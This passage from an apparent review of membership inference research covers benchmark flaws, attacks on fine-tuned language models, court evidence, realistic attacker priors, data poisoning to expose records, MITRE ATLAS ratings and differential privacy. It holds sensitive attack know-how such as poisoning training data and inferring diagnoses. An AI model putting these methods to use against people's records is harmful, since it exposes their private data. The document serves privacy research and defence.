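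Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested the extent of this with classifiers that never query the model. The simplest labelled a text a member if the latest date in it was before 2023. On WikiMIA it caught 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack caught 43.2%. A classifier trained on word counts caught 94.7%. They also tested such classifiers on seven other benchmarks, five of which are in the table.

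| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier that never queries the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
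| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Some of these benchmarks were carefully designed to avoid the problem. The Project Gutenberg set matched books by original publication year, but Meeus and colleagues found that a word-count classifier could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because the site had changed the standard text at the front and back of its files. After they cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The books that went online later had more modern formatting and fewer racial slurs. Even a one-month gap produces differences in the text. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, than papers from February.

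When a blind classifier beats the published attacks, we can't tell from the benchmark whether the attacks learned anything from the models. On the month-against-month papers, the two scores are practically equal, so we can learn little about the attack by comparing them. But the attack catches 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is hardly alarming in any case.

A random split is the better test. On random samples from the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to guessing, as it should. They then ran five attacks from 2024, whose papers had all reported improvements, on a lightly de-duplicated version of that split. None did meaningfully better than guessing against a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

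The same classifier's results also cast doubt on the GitHub exception. On the GitHub texts in that de-duplicated version, the classifier scored 0.68 without access to the language model, about as well as many of Duan and colleagues' attacks had done with access. So much code is duplicated that the files left after cleaning are unusual. On the biomedical papers with at most 20% overlap, the classifier scored 0.78, compared with 0.79 for the best attack.

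Researchers still use these benchmarks. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) describes a white-box attack based on a model's attention patterns, the internal weights that govern how much each token draws on the others. A trained classifier predicts membership from how these patterns change between layers and when the attacker alters the text. On WikiMIA, the attack reached an AUC of 0.996 against a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and identified 87.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. However, counting words gives an AUC of 0.99 on the same benchmark. The paper also compares how well the raw signals separate members from non-members, using the GitHub texts from Duan and colleagues' benchmark. Those texts are the one part of that benchmark where Meeus and colleagues found a telltale difference between the two groups even after light cleaning. Attention may well carry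 a membership signal, but neither result can establish it.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning restores the conditions in which the attacks work well. The training set is small, the developer usually makes several passes over it, and the attacker may already have an excellent reference model in the public model that the developer started from. The data is also more likely to be private, such as a company's support tickets or a clinic's notes.

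In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) first studied where the membership signal is. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 educational texts for three passes and recorded how much the loss on each token fell. The average reduction was 0.393 for members and almost as large, 0.331, for held-out texts from the same source. The largest reductions were on the vocabulary of the subject, which members and non-members share, and a few such tokens can dominate the average for a whole text.

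Their attack, WBC, is designed to stop those few tokens from dominating:

1. compute the loss on every token of the text under the fine-tuned model and under the reference model;
2. slide a window of a few tokens along the text;
3. at each position, count one vote for membership if the fine-tuned model's total loss in the window is lower than the reference model's, however large or small the difference;
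4. take the share of positions that voted for membership, repeat for several window lengths, and average.

In an invented example, a text has 100 windows. The fine-tuned model does much better in two of them, which contain technical terms, and very slightly worse in the other 98. Average loss classifies the text as a member, but WBC gives it a score of 0.02. If the fine-tuned model instead does very slightly better in 80 windows, WBC gives a score of 0.8, regardless of its loss on the technical terms.

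Across eleven fine-tuning datasets, WBC had an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 14.6% of members, and the best earlier attack identified 5.2%. It also outperformed the earlier attacks at 0.1%. The attacker needs the loss on each token from both the fine-tuned model and a reference model. Anyone who downloads openly released weights can compute these losses, and some standard software for serving models can return them through an interface. A chat product that returns only text doesn't provide them. WBC still outperformed the earlier attacks when the reference model was not the one the developer had started from.

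Another 2026 attack, Chen, Ma and colleagues' *Pop Quiz Attack*, needs only the target model's answers. A language model turns each candidate text into four multiple-choice questions about its details, and the attacker puts them to the target. If the target gets at least two right, the attacker classifies the text as a member. The researchers collected four datasets of material from after the models' cutoffs. They fine-tuned six models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on half of each dataset and kept the other half as non-members. The average AUC was 0.873. GPT-4o was the most vulnerable, averaging 0.950 on the three datasets that OpenAI's rules allowed the researchers to use. Questions about numbers worked less well than questions about text.

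This is a strong average from very little access, but the quiz is weak evidence that a model was trained on any particular text. A model that picks at random among four options gets at least two of the four questions right about 26% of the time. Even if the attacker requires all four to be right, random picking succeeds about 0.4% of the time, so four questions can't bring the false-positive rate down to 0.1% unless the model does worse than chance on unseen texts. More questions per text would help, if the text has enough facts to ask about.

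Tests on fine-tuned models can also use members and non-members that differ in ways besides membership. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) propose a white-box attack that slightly changes the model's weights to raise its loss on a candidate, then measures how far its internal state moves. They point out that many attacks perform little better than chance once members and non-members come from the same distribution. Yet their own non-members are questions about events after the model's cutoff, or questions with a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. A model can react differently to "the capital of France is Paris" and "the capital of France is Lyon" without having trained on either sentence in that form. Their results therefore can't show whether the attack detects that a particular record was in the training data or only that the model knows a fact.

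### Many texts at once

The signal from a single pre-training text is weak, but a publisher or prolific author has thousands of texts. If a developer probably used all or none of them, an auditor can add up their signals.

Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single texts, and its scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Averaging the scores of 100 texts that are all members or all non-members would then give an AUC of about 0.90, and averaging 400 would give about 0.99. Real texts from one source are not independent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

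Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found this kind of effect in practice. They combined paragraph scores into document scores, and then into a score for a collection of documents. They concluded that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester presents many documents together. One document is usually not enough. Meeus and colleagues tried two document-level attacks on complete research papers from a random split of the Pile and got results barely better than guessing.

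Adding up scores also adds up errors in the comparison. If the suspect texts differ slightly from the known non-members in date or style, that difference stands out more with each added text. With 400 texts, even a trivial mismatch can lead to a confident but false conclusion that the model was trained on the suspect texts.

A person's privacy risk depends on how many of their texts are in the training data. The weak signal gives some protection to a patient with one letter in a pre-training collection, but less to someone whose blog ran for fifteen years.

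### Could membership inference prove that a model trained on someone's text?

Authors, news publishers and image libraries have sued AI developers over training data, and several research groups have proposed using membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that it can't serve as such evidence.

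This kind of evidence needs a known false-positive rate. The accuser has to show that a model not trained on the text would rarely behave this way. Measuring that directly would mean training the same model many times without the text and counting how often the test still flags the text as training data. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the training recipe, and they couldn't pay for the runs.

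Zhang and colleagues review the substitutes that researchers have proposed. Texts from after the cutoff differ from the disputed text in the same ways that spoil WikiMIA. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces these differences, but it helps only an owner whose text appeared in that short period, and developers' stated cutoffs are not always accurate. The developer might also have collected that source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested texts are members.

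For the third substitute, an author could compare the published text with unpublished versions that were equally likely to be published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could as easily have been about Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, the model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because publication led to encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter, and the model trained on those. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a novel, which some authors have offered in court as evidence, doesn't show that it trained on the novel.

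An earlier paper, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022), raised a related difficulty by showing that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. If an auditor presented an attack's result in court, the accused company could respond by showing how poorly the attack performs on records similar to the disputed one.

Several groups have replied by changing the question. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, give up on verdicts about single texts. Their method produces a list of suspected members and limits the expected share of the list that is wrong:

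1. score the candidates and a set of known non-members with any existing attack;
2. give each candidate a p-value, the share of known non-members that look at least as much like members, counting the candidate itself among them (with 999 known non-members, of which 4 look at least as suspicious, it is 5/1,000, or 0.005);
3. scale the p-values down according to an estimate of how many candidates are members;
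4. sort them, and accept the longest list in which the last p-value is no larger than the error limit times the list's length divided by the number of candidates.

With 100 candidates and a 5% limit, a list of 20 is acceptable if its largest p-value is at most 0.01. About one of the 20 may be wrong, and the method doesn't identify which one. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) takes a similar approach.

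In one test with a 5% limit, 4.9% of the texts on Liu and colleagues' lists were wrong, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method. The guarantee assumes that the known non-members resemble the non-members among the candidates, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues reject. The test doesn't challenge this assumption because it uses WikiMIA, whose non-members are all recent. In a real dispute, the candidate that the developer never used might be an article from 2015. It would look like WikiMIA's members, and the method would put it on the list. Since the guarantee holds for any scoring method, a program that only reads dates would also satisfy it on WikiMIA.

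*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) accepts much of the criticism, including that owners rarely keep a matching set of unpublished texts, that slight differences between the published and unpublished texts inflate false positives, and that a dishonest owner could deliberately supply mismatched texts to frame a developer. It proposes that a neutral party generate artificial texts in the owner's style and correct for the differences that generation introduces. This would supply the missing comparison set but wouldn't solve the Harry Potter problem, because an artificial novel, like an unpublished one, has no fans writing about it.

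*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a test for services that return only text. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on the disputed dataset and measures how much its outputs shift. The paper found that the shift is larger when the model had already trained on that data. To judge how large a shift is suspicious, the auditor uses texts that the model has certainly not seen, so the result again depends on whether those texts are comparable to the disputed data.

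These methods may be good enough for a regulator deciding which developer to inspect, since an inspection can correct a mistaken lead. But when they are used as proof against a developer who denies the charge, Zhang and colleagues' main objection still applies to ordinary text already on the web.

That objection doesn't apply if the owner prepares before publishing. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, hidden in the page's code where a crawler would copy it but no reader would quote it. The site could then compare the model's loss on the real number with its loss on the alternatives. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is as likely as any other to have a low loss, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest 1,000 of a billion is one in a million. The site can calculate this without retraining a model. It could also watermark its text by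 slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen set of words, then check whether the model favours them too. Neither precaution helps an author whose books came out ten years ago. That author's remaining option is to get the model to reproduce the text.

### Hard to attack, yet able to recite

Plaintiffs have generally relied on this stronger kind of evidence. If a short prompt makes a model output several sentences of a distinctive text word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. This shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the developer used the owner's own copy, since the passage may have been quoted on another site.

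A model can resist membership inference on average and still recite a small fraction of its training texts. If a model can recite one member in 1,000 and an attack recognises only those, the attack's AUC is 0.5005. In a training set of a billion texts, that model could recite a million of them.

Membership inference measures how much training on a text changed the model's probability for it, while extraction depends on how high the final probability is. Suppose a model would produce a 50-token passage with a probability of 1 in 10⁶⁰ if it had never trained on it, and 1 in 10⁴⁰ if it had. A strong attack might detect that change, but the model would almost certainly never output the passage. Conversely, a model can reproduce a popular software licence that appears thousands of times in its training data, but removing any one copy would barely change the licence's probability, so an attack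 can't tell whether that copy was included.

Hayes and colleagues checked the first case directly. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA had ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. For each of those 713, they gave the 140-million-parameter model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. None was extractable in practice. For the most exposed text, the probability was around 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the continuation at least once.

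This result comes from one small model after a single pass over its data, so it doesn't show that the overlap is always empty. The experiment also tested only one direction, from membership to extraction. Membership tests can still help with extraction, and Zaree and colleagues report that their attention-based attack improved it. But a low AUC doesn't show that a model won't reproduce private text, so developers have to test for that separately.

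## How much does a real attacker learn?

Laboratory tests usually give the attacker a complete copy of the record, data similar to the training data, and an even chance that the record was in the training set. A nosy neighbour or an insurer would rarely have all these advantages. Researchers disagree about how much risk remains without them, and a group at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Catalonia argues that very little does.

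### What an attacker needs

To run a membership inference attack, the attacker must already have the record, often in nearly its exact form. The more of the record the attack requires, the less the attacker can learn from it.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to models trained on patients' health records. Its membership test gives the model part of a patient's history and reads the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The paper argues that detecting membership doesn't by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the developer removed names from the data. An attack that worked with much less information about the patient would be far more concerning. A model fails the paper's test only if a prompt that reveals membership also identifies one individual, for instance through a unique diagnosis. That seems a sensible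 standard, though a relative or employer may know enough dates and events to write such a prompt.

The strongest attacks also need data similar to the target model's training data, and some knowledge of how the developer trained the model. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes that LiRA assumes the attacker knows the target's architecture and training settings in detail. A hospital that publishes a paper about its model reveals most of these details. If a company keeps them secret, an attacker can still guess them.

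Query access is usually easy to get, but a motive is less common, because the attacker must care whether a particular person's record was in the data and have no easier way to find out. An employer who wants to know about an applicant's health could search social media or ask around. Membership inference makes more sense for an organization that already holds detailed records on many people, such as an insurer, a data broker or a government agency.

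### The effect of the prior

Suppose that an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is close to what LiRA achieves on CIFAR-10. An attacker runs it on 100,000 people. The number of flagged people who really are members depends on the prior:

| Prior | Members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
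| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

For a prior *p*, the formula is

precision = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR).

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 100 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 100 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 10. An attacker who gets no flag learns almost nothing, because the attack misses 90% of members.

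The prior depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose the model is trained only on patients with HIV, 4 people in 1,000 have HIV, and a quarter of them are in the training data. If the attacker knows nothing relevant about a neighbour, the prior probability that the neighbour is in the training data is 0.1%, and a flag raises the probability that the neighbour has HIV from 0.4% to about 9%. If the attacker has seen a pill bottle and thinks there is a 40% chance that the neighbour has HIV, the prior is 10%, and a flag raises the probability of HIV to about 94%.

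The attack is poor at finding patients among strangers but good at confirming a suspicion. Someone who screens 100,000 strangers, 0.1% of whom are members, gets a list on which 91% of the names are wrong. The list could still harm the people on it, since each is about 90 times as likely to be a member as the average stranger screened.

An attacker's prior probability that someone is in the training data is often highest when membership reveals the least about that person. If a hospital trains on most of its patients and the attacker drove a neighbour there, the prior may be above 50%, but confirming membership tells the attacker nothing new. A rare-disease registry that enrols nearly every patient in a country is more worrying, because membership reveals the diagnosis. The prior for a random person is tiny, but for someone the attacker already suspects of having the disease, it is almost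 as high as the attacker's confidence in that suspicion.

### LiRA under less favourable conditions

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested LiRA without some of its usual advantages. The attacker still had 256 reference models and data from the same source as the target's, but the developer took standard precautions against overfitting, such as altering the training images in more ways, randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout) and penalising large weights. In another version, the developer started from a model already trained on ImageNet. The table gives the true-positive rate of the best LiRA variant at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

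| Training | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR | CIFAR-100: test accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe from the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| With more precautions against overfitting | 94.1% | 3.5% | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| Also starting from an ImageNet model | 97.0% | 0.8% | 83.6% | 2.4% |

Under the original recipe, the CIFAR-10 models' average loss on new pictures was 71 times their loss on training pictures. The precautions brought this ratio below 2 without hurting accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez followed one variant throughout and put the total fall in LiRA's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 at 20-fold. Comparing the best variant at each stage gives a fall of about 12-fold on CIFAR-10 and under 7-fold on CIFAR-100.

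Most papers set the attack's threshold using the target model's own scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it from the reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On CIFAR-10 models with the extra precautions, the rate averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. The attack must therefore have made far more mistakes on a few target models than on the rest, and an attacker can't tell which kind they are facing. Precision averaged 91% at a prior of 10% and 67% at a prior of 1%. When the developer also started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, precision at the 10% prior averaged 71%.

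The attack's results also vary from run to run. At very strict thresholds, LiRA flags a substantially different set of records when the attacker repeats everything with new random choices in training. Jebreel and Sánchez cite an earlier comparison of six attacks, in which two runs of the same attack usually shared less than 40% of the records that either run flagged. The ranking of records from most to least exposed varied less.

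This is good evidence that the usual figures overstate the risk to well-trained image classifiers. The evidence is weaker for models whose developers skip these precautions, since precision on the overfitted models stayed high even at low priors. Nobody knows how many deployed models resemble those in the first row of the table more than those in the last.

### Five conditions for a real threat

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), by members of the same group, lists five conditions that must all hold before an attack on a classifier is a genuine threat to privacy. It checks 13 influential attacks against these conditions. The original papers had tested those attacks on 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

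| Condition | How the review tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership would disclose something sensitive beyond doubt | The training data cover a whole population, no two people match what the attacker knows but differ in the secret, and the attacker's knowledge is plausible | No dataset covers a whole population |
| The model isn't overfitted | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 combinations pass, 27 fail, 24 lack the figures |
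| The model is good enough to deploy | Test accuracy is within 5% of the best known result | 12 pass, 38 fail, 11 lack the figures |
| The attack is reliable | Precision is at least 95% at a prior of 10% | 16 pass |
| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model, a fairly simple decision rule and few queries | 5 of the 13 attacks pass |

No combination passes the last four conditions together. The two that come closest pass three, and both attack models that recognise handwritten digits.

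Jebreel and colleagues' main argument, which they call the membership paradox, concerns the first condition. If the training data cover only part of a population, the attacker may find a member who matches what they know about the target, but somebody else might match too, so the target can plausibly deny being that member. If the data cover everyone, as a national census does, the target can't claim that the member is someone else, but everyone already knows that the target is in the data. Either way, they argue, the attack can't reveal a secret for certain.

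From this they conclude that the drawbacks of strong defences such as differential privacy are out of proportion to the risk. They write that even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences in medicine, particularly for diagnosing rare diseases. They advise developers to check whether the training data could support a disclosure beyond doubt. If so, the developer should avoid overfitting and change the risky data, for instance by training on only a sample of it or by replacing unusual values with artificial ones. If not, the developer should avoid any protection that makes the model less accurate. They also suggest that regulators consider relaxing their rules.

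Both sides of the paradox have gaps. In the standard membership game, the attacker holds the target's full record. It doesn't matter that other people share the target's age and postcode, because a complete medical history or genome belongs to one person. A complete dataset also makes membership obvious only if the attacker knows who belongs to the population. A register of every HIV patient in a country covers its whole population, but the patients' identities are secret. The review itself accepts that revealing membership can violate privacy when the dataset has a sensitive subject, such as addiction treatment.

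It also sets a demanding standard of proof. To reach 95% precision at a prior of 10%, an attack's true-positive rate must be at least 171 times its false-positive rate. That standard is reasonable for a public accusation, but an insurer setting prices or a jealous partner will act on much weaker evidence. Jebreel and colleagues concede that uncertain results may give an attacker leads to investigate.

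The affordability condition eliminates eight of the 13 attacks, including LiRA, partly because it rules out any attack that needs two or more extra models. Yet LiRA's 256 reference models for a small image classifier take only about a day to train. The rule is lenient for very large models, since almost no one can train even one extra model of that size.

Some of the failures also reflect information missing from the original papers. Against a model trained on Texas hospital records, LiRA identified 33.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one of the best results in the survey. At a prior of 10%, that gives a precision of 97%. Jebreel and colleagues had no accuracy figures for the model, so they couldn't judge whether it was overfitted or good enough to deploy.

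The paper's criticism of how researchers test attacks is well supported. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, only seven used a target model that was neither overfitted nor far behind the best available. The paper's conclusion covers only classifiers. It leaves generative models, which other researchers have shown to memorise and leak training data, for future work.

### Plausible deniability

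Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, explains deniability with an attacker called Alice and her neighbour Neil. Alice knows Neil's age, job and postcode, and finds that a record with those values was in the training data. Neil can say the record belongs to someone else. If she finds two such records with very different incomes, she still hasn't learned Neil's income. Neil's denial is more believable when the training data covers a smaller share of the population.

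Someone can plausibly deny that a record was in the training data even when the attacker has the exact record, because attacks also flag similar records that were not in the data. Rezaei and Liu measured false-positive rates on such records up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. The overall rate can still be low because the records that attacks identify are mostly outliers, and standard test sets contain few records similar to them.

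In this hypothetical trial, the auditor has every advantage, including the model's weights, unlimited queries and data from the same source. To discredit the attack, the accused company looks for records that resemble the flagged ones but that both sides agree were not in the training data. It can do this without knowing how the attack works, by searching a public collection, generating records with another model, or slightly altering a known non-member until the target model treats it like a member. If the attack flags these records too, the judge dismisses the case.

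Rezaei and Liu compare this with forensic science. DNA analysts adjust the probability of a chance match for the suspect's ethnic group, because some variants are more common in some groups. In studies of matching bullets to guns, the false-positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when the options didn't always include the right gun. Rezaei and Liu conclude that current attacks can show that a model memorised a type of record, but can't reliably show which record of that type it trained on. They still accept that investigators could use the attacks to look for further evidence.

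*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes another reply available to the model's owner, a "proof of repudiation", which is a plausible training history that leaves out the disputed record. The method builds on the finding that a developer can sometimes forge a training history by replacing one batch of records with another that has almost the same effect on the model. In the paper's experiments, owners could produce these proofs efficiently.

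Both results are more useful to companies than to the people in the data. A patient whose insurer raises their premium after a membership test may never learn why, so they have no chance to deny anything. Lookalike records may not protect a person if those records are also theirs. Rezaei and Liu point out that in face recognition, each cluster of similar pictures probably belongs to one person. An attack that can't tell which photograph of a person was in the training data may still reveal that the data included that person.

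### People with unusual records

Average results also hide differences between people, since an attack that looks harmless on average can still identify a few members reliably. In one test in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), the loss threshold's precision never got far above 50% on an even mix of members and non-members. A different attack, which adds random noise to a record and counts how often the model's loss rises, reached about 99% by flagging only its most confident cases. According to Jebreel and colleagues' survey, this second attack had a precision of 97.5% on shopping records at a prior of 9%. The target model was badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training data and 71% on new data.

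In medical data, these cases may not be spread evenly. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports a large audit of medical imaging models in which the risk was concentrated in a small fraction of patients and was higher for larger architectures. Some groups were overrepresented among these patients, partly because they had fewer patients in the data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found more leakage for minority subgroups on every dataset it tested. A model has fewer other members to learn from in a small group, so adding one person's record changes its predictions for that person more.

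Jebreel and Sánchez's results weaken the case for protecting only the few most exposed people, because a single run of an attack can't reliably identify them. But if a different set of patients is exposed each time a hospital retrains its model, patients have little reason to feel reassured.

A person's record may also be in the training data of several models. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) tested models trained for different tasks on the same pictures of skin lesions. An attack on the model that predicted the patient's age had an AUC of only 0.521. Combining the outputs of several models made the attack substantially stronger, and the model that predicted the lesion's location on the body was especially useful. Hospitals often train several models on one group of patients, so testing each model separately can miss a risk that they create together.

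### Attackers who add training data

In the standard game, the attacker cannot influence the training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who can insert a few records before training, which is called data poisoning. Outsiders can sometimes do this because many developers collect data from the public web or from their users.

Inserting correct copies of the target record into the training data would work against the attacker, who wants the real record to make as much difference as possible. The model would fit the record well whether or not the real one was there, so the attacker could no longer tell the two cases apart.

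Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier that labels an input by a majority vote of its nearest training records. Suppose it uses five neighbours and the target record's true label is "healthy". The attacker inserts four copies of the target record, two labelled "healthy" and two labelled "ill", plus a slightly altered copy labelled "ill". If the real record is in the data, the five nearest records are the four copies and the real one, and "healthy" wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered copy takes the fifth place and "ill" wins. The attacker can therefore learn from a single prediction whether the person's record is in the data.

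The attack is less exact on neural networks because they don't count votes. Tramèr and colleagues inserted mislabelled copies of the target picture, which push the model towards the wrong answer unless the real record is also in the training data. Eight inserted pictures, about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training data, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a prior of 1%, precision is 86% with poisoning and about 41% without it. At a prior of 0.1%, precision with poisoning is 37%.

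Poisoning increased exposure most for the records that were originally best protected, and it made ordinary records about as exposed as outliers. This undermines the argument that only unusual people need to worry. Poisoning also reduced the need for reference models, so the attack took less computation.

When several organisations train a model together, one of them may supply a large share of the data. An attacker who supplied half could cut the membership attack's errors on everyone else's records by a factor of eight, without choosing a target in advance. Encrypting the training process so that no organisation sees another's data doesn't prevent this, because the attacker follows the procedure and only chooses what data to contribute.

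To target one person with this attack, the attacker must have a good approximation of that person's record before training begins, and a way to get altered copies of it into the training data. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to disguise the inserted records, so a developer who removes near-duplicates or checks labels might catch them. A hospital that trains only on its own patients' scans is much less exposed than a company that trains on whatever its users upload.

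### Membership tests as a route to other secrets

An attacker who knows most of a record can use membership tests to fill in the rest. Domingo-Ferrer describes testing the record with "disease = AIDS", then with "disease = cancer", and so on, to see which version the attack flags. Suppose there are 20 equally likely diagnoses and the attacker knows the patient is in the data. With the attack from the earlier table, a flagged diagnosis would be right about 84% of the time, but the attack would fail to flag the right diagnosis in nine cases out of ten.

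That calculation probably overestimates what the attacker learns. It assumes that the 19 wrong versions behave like ordinary non-members, but they are almost identical to a real member, and Rezaei and Liu found that attacks do worst on such records. Rebuilding a whole record this way is even harder. Domingo-Ferrer notes that if a record contains 64 bits or more, trying every possibility is as hard as guessing a random encryption key of that length.

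Poisoning also helps with these attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues used it to infer people's gender from a model trained on census data, the true-positive rate rose 30-fold. They also planted a secret six-digit number in a language model's training text. The attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it without poisoning, and 230 after inserting 64 poisoned sentences.

A successful membership attack is therefore a warning that a model depends on individual records. How serious the warning is depends on what the records contain. Jebreel and colleagues themselves call membership inference a building block for extraction and reconstruction. A failed attack is weaker evidence that a model protects its records, because a model that resists membership inference on average can still reproduce some of its training text.

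### Has anyone done it?

There seems to be no public record of anyone using membership inference outside research to find out something private about a person. The main catalogue of attacks on AI systems gives a similar picture. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATLAS, a knowledge base of the techniques that attackers use or could use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three maturity levels:

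- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates both "Infer Training Data Membership" (AML.T0024.000) and model inversion Feasible, its lowest rating. It rates copying a model by querying it Realized. The parent entry for membership inference, which covers getting private information out of a model through its query interface, is also rated Realized, so a reader who looked only at that entry could wrongly conclude that attackers had already used membership inference.

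The rating is arguably one level too low. Shokri and colleagues attacked models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and Chen, Ma and colleagues attacked fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. Neither attack was a real incident. The researchers supplied the training data in both cases, so it's debatable whether these count as demonstrations on realistic systems.

Defenders use MITRE's ratings to decide what to work on. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a new filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. They also say that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has made it easier for outsiders to submit case studies, so a reported incident could change the rating quickly.

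But someone has to notice an incident before they can report it. A membership query looks like any other query to the model's operator, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights sends the operator no queries at all. A person whose data is in the training set sees only the consequence, perhaps a rejected application or a rumour, and has no reason to connect it with a model they may not know exists. Companies whose models are copied are better placed to notice and report it, because they have logs, security staff and a commercial interest in complaining. The difference between the two ratings may partly reflect who notices the attack.

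The lack of known incidents is fairly good evidence that some kinds of attack are rare. A blackmailer has to contact the victim, and a criminal who sells lists of patients has to advertise them, so if either were common, a case would probably have come to light. It is much weaker evidence about an insurer, an intelligence agency or a former partner who checks a few names and tells no one. A better reason to think these attacks are rare is that such people often have easier ways to find out the same thing.

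## What does differential privacy guarantee, and at what cost?

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation, which in machine learning is the trained model. The developer adds random noise during training so that removing any one record would change the probability of producing any given model only slightly. An attacker who studies the model can therefore learn little about whether that record was used. Differential privacy is the main defence against membership inference that comes with a proof, but it makes models less accurate and more expensive to train, and the strength of the guarantee varies enormously with the developer's settings.

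### The definition

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, start from the standard definition. Let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be a training program that makes random choices. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

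The limit applies in both directions, whichever dataset is treated as the first. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At an epsilon of 0 they must be equal, at 1 one can be up to 2.7 times the other, and at 8 nearly 3,000 times. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that ratio. Developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records, because a program that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of exactly that size. Together, epsilon and delta are the privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter.

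Differential privacy limits only how much any one record can affect the trained model. The model can still learn that smoking causes cancer, and anyone can then infer that a smoker is at higher risk, even if that smoker contributed no data.

The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. No later processing of the model can weaken it, so the developer can publish the weights. But reusing the same records uses up more of the privacy budget, and in the simplest accounting the epsilons add up. If a hospital trains three models on the same patients' records, each with an epsilon of 2, the total epsilon is 6.

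### The limit on any attack

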